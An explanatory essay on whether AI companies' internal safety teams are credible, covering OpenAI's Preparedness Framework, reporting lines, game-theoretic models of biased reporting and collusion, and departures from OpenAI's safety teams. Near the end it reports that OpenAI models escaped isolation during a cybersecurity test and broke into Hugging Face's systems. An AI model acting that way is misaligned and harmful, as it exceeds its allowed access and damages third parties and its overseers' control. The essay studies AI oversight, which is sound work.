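# Can an AI company's internal safety team be credible when it reports to the chief executive?

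## What does a safety team at an AI company do, and to whom does it answer?

A safety team at an AI company is a group of employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harm that the company's own models could do. This work matters most for frontier models, which are among the most generally capable at the time, because nobody has long experience of what they can do. Outsiders can rarely repeat the team's tests before a model is released, because the company controls the computers it runs on and chooses who may use it. Legislators, customers and the public therefore rely heavily on the company's own account, and the people who produce that account usually answer to executives who also want to release the model.

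Developers set out the rules for this work in a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One recurring element is accountability, with developers saying they intend to set up internal and external oversight of how they carry out the policy. But the policies differ in their details, which determine how much a safety team can do.

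### Four jobs under one name

"Safety" covers at least four kinds of work at an AI company, often done by separate teams. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described in some detail how it divides this work.

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what people intend, including in situations its developers did not foresee. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) assigned this work to its safety and alignment research teams, which also work on making models robust and reliable. These teams mostly produce methods, such as better ways to train a model or to detect when it deceives its users.

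Testing for dangerous capabilities has a narrower aim, which is to establish whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a known biological weapon, or could break into a well-defended network without human help. OpenAI gave this task to its preparedness team, which identifies, forecasts and measures such capabilities. The team's results can delay a launch if they show that a model has dangerous capabilities.

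Other staff build safeguards into products so that not every user can access a model's dangerous capabilities. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run software that flags or blocks suspicious use, and check who customers are before granting them wider access. OpenAI's platform safety teams write the usage policies, act against users who violate them, monitor how models behave in use, and share what they learn with the other safety teams.

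Checking that the company followed its own rules is a separate job, done partly by lawyers and compliance officers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. The framework provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether the risk managers follow the stated procedures. The people who may propose changes to it include the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, which suggests that responsibility for safety is spread across several departments.

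Commercial pressure affects these jobs at different points. A capability tester may produce a result in an afternoon that delays a product, while an alignment researcher may work for years without producing one. People who build safeguards may have to judge whether their own work is good enough. Similarly, Schuett (2024) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it during training, and that their strong incentives to ship quickly might lead them, consciously or not, to play down a worrying result. A separate team may test the model again before release. The size of a company's safety staff is therefore a poor guide to how many of them, if any, could delay or stop a launch.

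### One release, from test result to board

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, an advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive decides, and the board of directors can overrule the decision. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so some of these details may change.

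The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It addresses only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

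Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is good at hacking. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

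The group may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it may ask for a closer study by expert attackers or outside evaluators. The framework leaves room for "holistic judgment", so the group's members have discretion beyond the test scores, and the decision can depend on who they are.

If the model has reached High, a second document, the Safeguards Report, matches each way severe harm could occur with the measures against it, and includes evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

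Every recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the advisory group's participation, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The group can advise against a training run or release but lacks stop authority, the power to delay or halt one.

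The chief executive answers to the board, which acts mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review decisions and demand reports from the executives, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Version 2 does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand, so its power is useful only if it learns of a problem and considers it serious enough to act on.

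Part of this process became public in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a model called Astra had performed so strongly in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. If a model is found to have reached Critical, version 2 requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not made that finding at that point, and it paused only the Astra work that fell short of its stricter security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements. The pause is some evidence that test results can stop work. But Help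 Net Security attributed it to the company as a whole, so it is unclear whether the advisory group asked for the pause or the executives acted on their own.

OpenAI describes the path more loosely in a later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, under the board committee's oversight, whereas Version 2 has the group review every release within the framework's scope. The word "may" could be casual drafting or reflect a change in the rewritten rules.

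### Three lines, and two senses of "reports to"

Large companies, especially banks, have a standard way to describe such arrangements, the three lines model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. It divides risk work among the people who run an activity, the people who oversee its risks, and the internal auditors who check both.

In Schuett's description, the first line provides the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line supplies expertise to the first, monitors it and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, an in-house team that takes no part in core operations. It assesses whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. External auditors and supervisory authorities are outside all three lines.

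A third line exists because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they seem to want to hear. A chief risk officer, the senior executive in charge of risk management, reports to the board on how large the risks are. The head of internal audit reports on how far the board can trust those estimates, and might warn that the method behind them is flawed.

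In these terms, alignment research and product safeguards belong mostly to the first line, since the people who do them help to make the product. Capability testing, compliance review and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belong to the second. None of these is internal audit, which is the third line. Drawing on public information up to 2024, Schuett saw no sign that frontier developers had an internal audit function, though he allowed that some might have one privately or under another name. The boundary between the first two lines is also easy to blur. For example, a tester whose manager runs model development is doing second-line work while reporting to the first line.

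A reporting line is the chain of people who direct, assess, pay and can dismiss an employee or team. Companies can split it in two, which an organisation chart may not show. Functional reporting covers the content of the work and the appointment and removal of the person who leads it. Administrative reporting covers daily management, such as office space, expenses and leave. A head of internal audit might have an administrative line to the chief executive and a functional line to the board's audit committee, which approves the audit plan and must consent to the auditor's dismissal. Saying that this person "reports to the chief executive" is accurate but omits the more important functional line to the committee.

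Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reports functionally to management. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) objected to the same feature of the earlier framework, arguing that the board is supposed to counterbalance the chief executive yet learns about dangers from groups whose membership the chief executive controls. The earlier framework at least had the chief executive consult the board on appointments, a step that version 2 does not mention.

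### How far the checker can stand from the checked

A safety team could answer to any of the following, in order of increasing distance from the people whose work it judges.

1. The head of research. The team sees each model early and can influence how colleagues build it. But a bad test result goes first to the person whose project it delays, and that person also writes the tester's performance review.
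2. The chief executive. The head of safety is now the equal of the head of research and can take a dispute to someone who has lawsuits and regulators to think about. The same someone has launch dates and investors to think about.
3. The chief executive and the board together. Typically the chief executive handles the administrative line and the directors the functional one, so that the executive cannot remove the head of safety alone.
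4. The board alone. Caputo proposes something close to this, on the model of independent government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. The board would ratify appointments, members would have protection against removal, and a separate fund would pay for the work. He concedes that this would add friction and draw resources away from products.
5. An outside body, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator. Its staff do not depend on the developer for their jobs. They may well depend on it for access: under version 2, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible".

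Reporting to the chief executive is thus a middle position, better than a place inside the research department but weaker than any arrangement that gives the directors a say over the team's leadership. This ranking is based only on distance, and a team far from the engineers may learn of a problem late or fail to understand it. Developers use this argument for keeping safety staff close. When OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

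### Present arrangements

After that change, most of OpenAI's safety staff sit below the middle position. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which cites Wired, the safety teams report to Glaese, as does Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems. So at least one layer of management separates the teams from the chief executive. Chen announced the change in a memo to staff, which suggests Glaese reports to him, though PYMNTS does not name her manager. Engadget noted that OpenAI also had a head of preparedness in July.

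In the table, "not confirmed" leaves open whether the company has made the answer public.

| Developer | Who heads safety | To whom that person reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety (August 2026) | Not confirmed; possibly Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| OpenAI, safety systems | Saachi Jain, interim head (July 2026) | Mia Glaese |
| Anthropic | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
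| Google DeepMind | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Meta | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| xAI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

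## What would make the team's word worth believing?

An organisation chart shows who can put pressure on a safety team, but an outsider also needs to know how much to rely on the team when it clears a model. The team's credibility is how far a listener should change their mind on hearing its verdict. If a legislator thinks a new model is probably safe, and has no reason to be more confident after the team clears it, the clearance has no credibility.

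The team's word is worth believing only if the team reports what it believes and is usually right. An honest team with poor tests will clear dangerous models in good faith, while a skilled team may find a danger and keep quiet about it. Even a team that is both honest and skilled can lack credibility if outsiders can't tell that it is, or if somebody filters its verdicts before they reach the public.

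### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a safety team's clearance, it is:

P(safe | cleared) = P(safe) × P(cleared | safe) ÷ P(cleared)

P(safe) is the listener's estimate, before hearing from the team, of the chance that a model is safe, P(cleared | safe) is the share of safe models that the team clears, and P(cleared) is the share of all models that it clears. The figures below are made up to show how the rule works.

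Suppose 900 of every 1,000 new models are safe, so an outsider starts out 90% confident that any one of them is safe. Suppose also that an independent team clears 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. Its 875 clearances then cover 855 safe models and 20 unsafe ones, so a clearance should raise the outsider's confidence to 97.7%. If a captured team, one that serves the interests of those it checks, clears 99% of the safe models and 90% of the unsafe ones, its clearance should raise that confidence only to 90.8%.

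Now suppose the independent team works exactly as before, with the same honesty and skill, but its objections go to a chief executive who withholds three in four of them from the public. An outsider who hears no objection should raise their confidence only to 91.7%. The team has lost most of its credibility solely because the chief executive withholds objections.

| What the outsider learns | Safe models (of 900) | Unsafe models (of 100) | Chance that the model is safe |
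|---|---|---|---|
| An independent team cleared the model | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |
| An honest team with weak tests, which misses 70% of unsafe models, cleared it | 855 | 70 | 92.4% |
| A captured team cleared it | 891 | 90 | 90.8% |
| Nobody has heard an objection, and the chief executive withholds three in four | 889 | 80 | 91.7% |

If the public hears that the team has objected, the estimate should drop sharply, whether or not the team is independent. It should fall from 90% to 36% if the independent team objects, and to 47% if the captured team does, because even a captured team objects to unsafe models far more often than to safe ones. So a weak reporting line mostly makes a team's reassurances less credible. Outsiders should still take its warnings seriously, though they will hear fewer of them.

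The chief executive's filter works only because outsiders cannot tell a withheld objection from a clearance. If the company had to publish a verdict on every model, a missing verdict would suggest an objection. Economists study this as "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) traces the approach to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981 and contrasts it with models in which people can say anything.

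### Why messages blur as interests diverge

A captured team need not tell outright lies. Vague language is often enough, and a result in game theory explains why.

Suppose a safety team knows how safe a model is, measured by a number *t* from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (harmless). A regulator does not know *t* and must choose *a*, the freedom with which people may use the model. The regulator wants *a* to equal *t*. The team wants slightly more freedom, *t* + *b*, where *b* measures how far its interests diverge from the regulator's. Sobel (2007) stresses in *Cheap Talk* that neither side's payoff depends on the message itself, so the team faces no direct penalty for exaggerating.

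Let *b* be 0.1. If the regulator took exact reports at face value, a team that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would expect this and adjust the report downward, the team would then exaggerate further, and exact figures would soon carry no information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a sender can credibly reveal only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such outcomes exist and supplied a correct one.

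In the usual textbook version, every value of *t* is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. With *b* at 0.01, the team can send up to seven distinguishable messages. With *b* at 0.1, it can send two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The regulator would respond to these with 0.15 and 0.65. The line falls at 0.3 because a team that sees exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between them. A model at 0.35 gets the same favourable verdict as one at 0.95. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message carries any information.

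A safety team's views can also diverge from the chief executive's because the team may attract people who are more worried about AI. The chief executive will then discount their warnings for the same reason that a regulator discounts the company's reassurances. Moving the team further from the executives might make it more credible to the public but less credible to the people who make the decisions.

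Several of Crawford and Sobel's assumptions fit a safety team poorly. One is that the expert reports on a single quantity, whereas a safety report covers several dangers. The economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh argue that cheap talk about one quantity is informative only if the incentive to exaggerate is not too large, but that even a strongly biased expert can be informative about several quantities at once. For example, a team that wants a release might be believed when it says a model is more dangerous in hacking than in biology, because swapping the two would not obviously help its case. Its ranking of risks could be more credible than its statement that the total risk is acceptable.

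The model also assumes that nobody can check the message or punish a false one. But outside testers can repeat some of a safety team's tests, and a false statement may damage a company's reputation or expose it to legal action. These risks make exaggeration less attractive, so messages can be more informative than the model allows.

Complexity may instead favour the company. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study an expert advising a listener who faces many options and knows little about their effects. They find an equilibrium in which the expert gets exactly the outcome she would choose with full authority. In Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, the outcome favours the listener. A regulator choosing among dozens of safeguards for a frontier model seems closer to the complex case. The regulator might learn a good deal from the developer and still end up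 with the developer's preferred policy.

### How a supervisor comes to side with the supervised

Crawford and Sobel assume that interests diverge. Jean Tirole's work helps explain how this could happen inside a company. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986), he argued that coalitions within an organisation may considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the flow of information up the hierarchy.

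His model has three people: a principal, who owns the enterprise; an agent, who does the work; and a supervisor, who watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent and sometimes finds nothing. She can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so she can always claim to have found nothing. Suppose that disclosure would cost the agent an amount *D*. The agent will then offer up to *D* for her silence. Side payments are awkward to make, so only a fraction *k* of their value reaches her. If *w* is her reward for reporting, she reports when

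*w* ≥ *k* × *D*

The principal can therefore raise the reward, reduce what the agent stands to lose, or make side payments harder.

In an AI company, the safety team is the supervisor, and the executives who want to release the model are the agent. The principal is the board or, more loosely, the public. *D* is large because a company that delays a release can lose revenue and its lead over competitors. *k* may also be close to 1, because a manager can openly grant ordinary favours such as a good performance review, a promotion or a bigger team, whereas a bribe has to be hidden.

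Tirole assumes that the principal sets the supervisor's reward, which makes his model more optimistic than the real situation. When a safety team answers to the chief executive, the person with the most to lose from a bad report may also control the reward for making it. Two things reduce this problem. Safety staff may care about their conscience and their standing among other researchers, which adds to *w* at no cost to the board. A failed test is also fairly hard evidence, difficult to explain away once somebody has written it down. But the overall judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable is much softer, and a team can slant it without hiding any document.

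A team can also skip the tests that would produce the evidence, which leaves no result for a later investigator to find. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor whom the agent pays to stop looking. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information and takes few resources. Thorough tests of a frontier model take scarce experts, computing power and time, so that condition may well not hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of developers, describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work and to sign off early so that a model can ship on time.

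### Five tests of independence

These problems raise five questions about a safety team: who appoints and removes it, who sets its pay and budget, what it can see, what it can stop, and whom it can tell. The answers to the first two affect whose interests the team comes to share. The third matters because a team can collude by not looking, and the last two determine whether its verdict reaches outsiders intact.

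An outsider can start with the company's published rules, which may state who chooses the head of safety, for how long, and whether the directors must agree to a dismissal. OpenAI's version 2, for example, leaves the advisory group's membership to the executives. Actual departures are better evidence than rules. An outsider can compare the company's explanation with that of the person who left, and note how long the post stayed empty.

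Pay and budgets are much harder to observe. It would help to know whether bonuses depend on launches, how much company stock the staff hold, and who approves the team's computing budget. An announced budget means little until the company reports what it spent. Public evidence can show that a team exists without showing how much power it has. The 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies partly on whether they "empower trust and safety teams". It gave Scale AI no credit on this point, although the company had launched a Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, and it found no evidence of such empowerment at Stability AI.

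Published test reports give some idea of what the team was able to examine. A good report includes which version of the model the team tested, how much time the team had, whether it could test the model with the usual refusals turned off, and what it did not test. If outside testers find an ability that the report missed, or users discover one after release, that suggests the team could not test properly, did not know how to, or kept quiet about what it found. An outsider may struggle to tell which of these happened, but any of them is a reason to trust the team's next clearance less.

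The power to block a release affects a safety team's credibility as well as safety. If the team can only advise, the company may release a model over an objection the public never sees. Outsiders can infer the team's agreement from a release only if the company needs its consent. In the invented example, that requirement would raise the outsider's estimate from 91.7% back to 97.7%, even if the chief executive still controlled every press release. Good evidence of this power would be a written veto, followed by at least one occasion when the team used it and the executives complied.

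The last test is whether the team's members have the right to go to the directors, a regulator or the public without the chief executive's permission. Outsiders can check whether the company publishes a verdict on every model, including dissents, and whether named people sign it. They can also check employment contracts, when these become public, for terms that forbid criticism of the company.

Failing one test can cancel success on the others. A team with secure jobs and full access to the model is of little use to outsiders if it isn't allowed to tell anyone what it finds. But strength on one test can partly make up for weakness on another. For example, a team that publishes its own verdicts needs stop authority less in order to be believed. Reporting to the chief executive most directly affects appointment and pay. A company could improve access, stop authority and disclosure without changing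 the reporting line. The same five questions apply to an outside auditor, including who pays.

### Why a delayed release tells more than a statement

A company can claim to pass all five tests whether or not it does. An outsider can learn more by looking for sacrifices that a company would not make unless it meant what it said.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) illustrates signalling with Michael Spence's account of education. Employers cannot see ability directly, but able workers find it easier to get a degree. A degree can therefore distinguish them, provided the higher wage isn't enough to make getting one worthwhile for less able workers. Economists call the outcome "separating" when different types of sender send different signals, and "pooling" when all types send the same signal and the observer learns nothing from it. If every AI developer has a safety team and a safety framework,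 outsiders can learn very little from this about which developers listen to their teams.

A public delay can help show whether a company takes its safety team's warnings seriously. Delaying means losing some revenue, but a company that believes the warnings also expects to avoid a possible accident. A company that ignores them sees no such benefit, so it has less reason to delay.

In the earlier example, the independent team objects to 125 of every 1,000 models and the captured team to 19. If an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have either kind of team, and every objection leads to a visible delay, one delay should raise the chance that the team is independent from 50% to 87%. Ten releases in a row without a delay should lower it from 50% to 24%. A team's record of clearing every model can therefore be evidence against its independence, unless there is some other reason to think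 that all ten models were safe.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal in AI. A company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the start on testing facilities, or accept ongoing costs, such as regular verification. It can also spend money that it may later recover, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret. Much of the spending on a safety team could belong to this last group, since research that makes models reliable also makes them easier to sell. Spending that a company may recover is a weaker signal than forgone sales.

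Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave up some sales in April 2026. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, published at the University of Maryland, it issued a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. The model was so capable at cyberattacks that Anthropic offered it only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare. This is better evidence than a promise to be careful. But the partners still got access, and calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities. The decision by itself also doesn't show whether the safety team could have insisted on it against the chief executive's wishes.

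A restriction may also have nothing to do with the safety team. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that OpenAI's limited release of its GPT-5.6 models reportedly came at the request of the US government. A company might also restrict a release because it is short of computing power or its product is not ready. The same doubt applies to later cases, including OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A delay is most informative when the company had already announced a date, the safety team's objection is on record, and the executives had been pressing to go ahead.

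Signals of this kind are also wasteful. In Sobel's basic model, nearly every sender has to put more into the signal than it would if the listener could see the truth. A careful developer might have to hold back a model for longer than the danger warrants to distinguish itself from a careless one. Letting outsiders see the team's verdicts directly could distinguish them with less waste.

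## What has happened to OpenAI's safety teams?

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI had at least five teams that people commonly counted as part of its safety work. It dissolved three and put a fourth under a research executive. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded the fifth, which OpenAI denies.

"AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. "Superalignment" was the company's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

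| Team | Founded | Job | Reporting line | End | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 2023 | Research on controlling very capable AI | Led by the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with Jan Leike | May 2024 | Under a year |
| AGI Readiness | Not confirmed | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Not confirmed | October 2024 | Not confirmed |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Not confirmed; the chief executive announced its leader | February 2026 | About 16 months |
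| Safety Systems | Not confirmed | Aligning models and testing them for danger | The chief executive until 2026; a research executive from July 2026 | Still exists | Continuing |
| Preparedness | 2023 | Measuring and forecasting severe risks | The head of safety systems (August 2026) | July 2026 or still exists | Nearly three years, or continuing |

The number of dissolved teams is a crude measure because the teams did different work. Safety Systems and Preparedness tested models before release. Superalignment did long-range research, and the other two had little to do with individual launches. An outsider deciding whether to trust OpenAI's clearance of a new model should care most about what happened to Safety Systems and Preparedness in summer 2026.

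### Superalignment and its computing power

Leike and OpenAI co-founder Sutskever left the company in May 2024. Leike said that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research.

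OpenAI had reportedly promised the team 20% of its computing power, and people dispute whether it delivered. The promise mattered because alignment researchers have to run experiments on large models, and they compete for computers with the staff who train the next product.

A promise of this kind is hard to check even when everyone is sincere. Suppose a company promises a fifth of its computing power when it has 100 units, and three years later it has 500. The promise could mean 20 units or 100. The company might also count work that makes a product follow instructions better, which the safety researchers might not regard as theirs. An outsider would need to know which total the company meant, the deadline, what counted as safety work, and how much computing power the team used each month.

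Departures continued after Superalignment ended. Fortune (2024) reported that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by August 2024, although some of the research may have continued under other names.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he left in October 2024, when the company broke it up. Brundage said that some of the team's work would pass to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Fortune (2024) noted that he did not say where the other staff would go.

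Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced a month earlier that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later transferred its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Gizmodo dates the change to February 2026 and treats the team as an apparent successor to Superalignment. That comparison seems too generous, because a team of seven with a mandate to promote the mission probably did little to check models. Disbanding it therefore removed less scrutiny than its name suggests.

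### The July 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI's safety teams reported to the chief executive, Sam Altman, for some time. Earlier in 2026 Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams, according to The Information. He wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres.

In July Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment. The same week, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him for the time being. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. If Chen reports to Altman, two managers now stand between the head of safety systems and the chief executive.

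Each extra manager is another point where an objection can stop. If each of the two managers passed on 80% of serious objections, Altman would hear 64% of them. This could happen even if both acted in good faith, because a manager who mistakenly believes she has resolved a problem has little reason to report it to her boss.

The July reorganisation was less of a break with the past than it looks. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes Heidecke's job as covering alignment, the reward systems used in training, and the tests for dangerous capabilities. So one executive was already responsible for both making models safer and measuring how dangerous they were. Stan also counts July as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The reorganisation changed the level at which one person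 oversaw both jobs, since Glaese is also responsible for research.

### Does Preparedness still exist?

On 17 August, several outlets relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The report linked the change to the company's preparations to sell shares to the public. OpenAI reportedly described the change as part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

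OpenAI denied the central claim the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. Constantin (2026) added the denial to her article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when she added the denial.

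The Financial Times said that OpenAI had given responsibility for each area to senior people inside existing teams, and OpenAI also describes leaders for each area in its statement. The two accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had an overview of all three areas. OpenAI could reply that Jain has one, and that the Safety Advisory Group looks across all three.

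Neither reply fully answers the concern, because a committee depends on the reports it receives and Jain has many other duties. Somebody has to notice, for instance, that a model's skill at hacking makes its skill at automating research more dangerous, and a team whose members work on both every day can do that more easily.

The team leader's new role lends some support to the Financial Times' report. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian account of that report, says that Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to lead the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI. OpenAI's denial mentions leaders for particular risks but no overall head of Preparedness. If nobody leads the whole team, it has at least lost the person whose main task was to combine its findings. If OpenAI named a new head and published the team's size and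 budget, outsiders could judge the dispute for themselves.

### Why people left

Several employees have publicly explained why they left. Leike's complaint about products is the clearest. Brundage had faced limits on what he could publish, as Fortune noted others at OpenAI had before him. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the culture of moving from launch to launch more than any missing rule. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

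Robinson's evidence deserves particular weight because he saw a dozen releases from the inside. But he is one person, and someone who decided to leave may remember the job less kindly than a colleague who stayed.

Other explanations are second-hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who knew many of the people involved, described the losses of 2024 as "people sort of individually giving up", while the company moved towards products. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* found that departing safety researchers often cited changes in company culture and too little investment in safety. That makes a common cause more plausible, though it doesn't cover those who left without comment.

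Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but the timing doesn't show that he left because he objected to it. He might equally have lost a contest for the larger job, or have already planned to leave and given Chen a reason to reorganise. Gizmodo concluded that there was no direct evidence that he left in protest. The same caution applies to Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who both left that summer, and to Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams who left in July.

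Another explanation is that OpenAI was replacing many of its leaders at once. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among those leaving. An unnamed source called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The source may have had an interest in saying so, and Axios did not tie the remark to anyone in safety. But the commercial departures show that the summer's turnover extended well beyond people who worried about risk.

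High turnover weakens a safety team even when the reasons for it are innocent. Scandinaro led Preparedness for about six months. A new head has had little time to learn which test results are unusual, or to build the standing needed to delay a launch. Staff who expect another reorganisation also have a reason to stay on good terms with any executive who might end up managing them.

### The case for integration

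In his memo to staff, Chen said that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had fallen greatly. As a result, he wrote, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". His solution was to involve safety staff in model development earlier and more directly.

An advantage of the new structure is that a safety researcher who attends early meetings can object while changes are still cheap. A separate team receives the finished model after its developers have chosen the training data, the rewards and the tools that the model can use. If the team then finds a serious fault, the company must either retrain the model at great expense or add safeguards around it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* made this point in favour of the new structure, but asked who would push back when safety conflicted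 with a release.

OpenAI had its own example that July, when staff using a model trained for long tasks in a limited internal trial saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring, then restored limited access. Each step used what people had learned in the one before, which would have been much harder for a team that worked at a distance and saw only the finished model.

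Some of the danger now also arises before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety team with authority only over launches would have had no occasion to intervene. To prevent such accidents, someone who understands safety has to be involved in the company's daily training and testing of models.

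But Chen's description of the pressure also supports independent checking. If release cycles are short, the executive in charge of research has more reason to accept a doubtful result and move on. She is now responsible both for progress and for judging whether it has become too risky. When the two conflict, she can settle the matter herself without the chief executive or the board ever learning of it. The aidatumpoint newsletter makes a similar objection, that the structure matters more than how many safety leaders have left.

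This objection applies even if Glaese is careful, because outsiders cannot observe her motives and her successor may have different ones. She led alignment before July and may well care more about safety than most executives would. Early influence makes a safety team more useful to the company, but it does not give outsiders more reason to believe the team's clearance.

### Can doing safety work and checking it be separated?

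Complete separation would be hard. People who design a test for deception need to know how developers train models, because the training affects how deception appears. They may also need to train a version of the model that almost never refuses. Alignment researchers do much the same work, and few people are good at it. A company that split these people into two groups with no contact would probably have worse tests.

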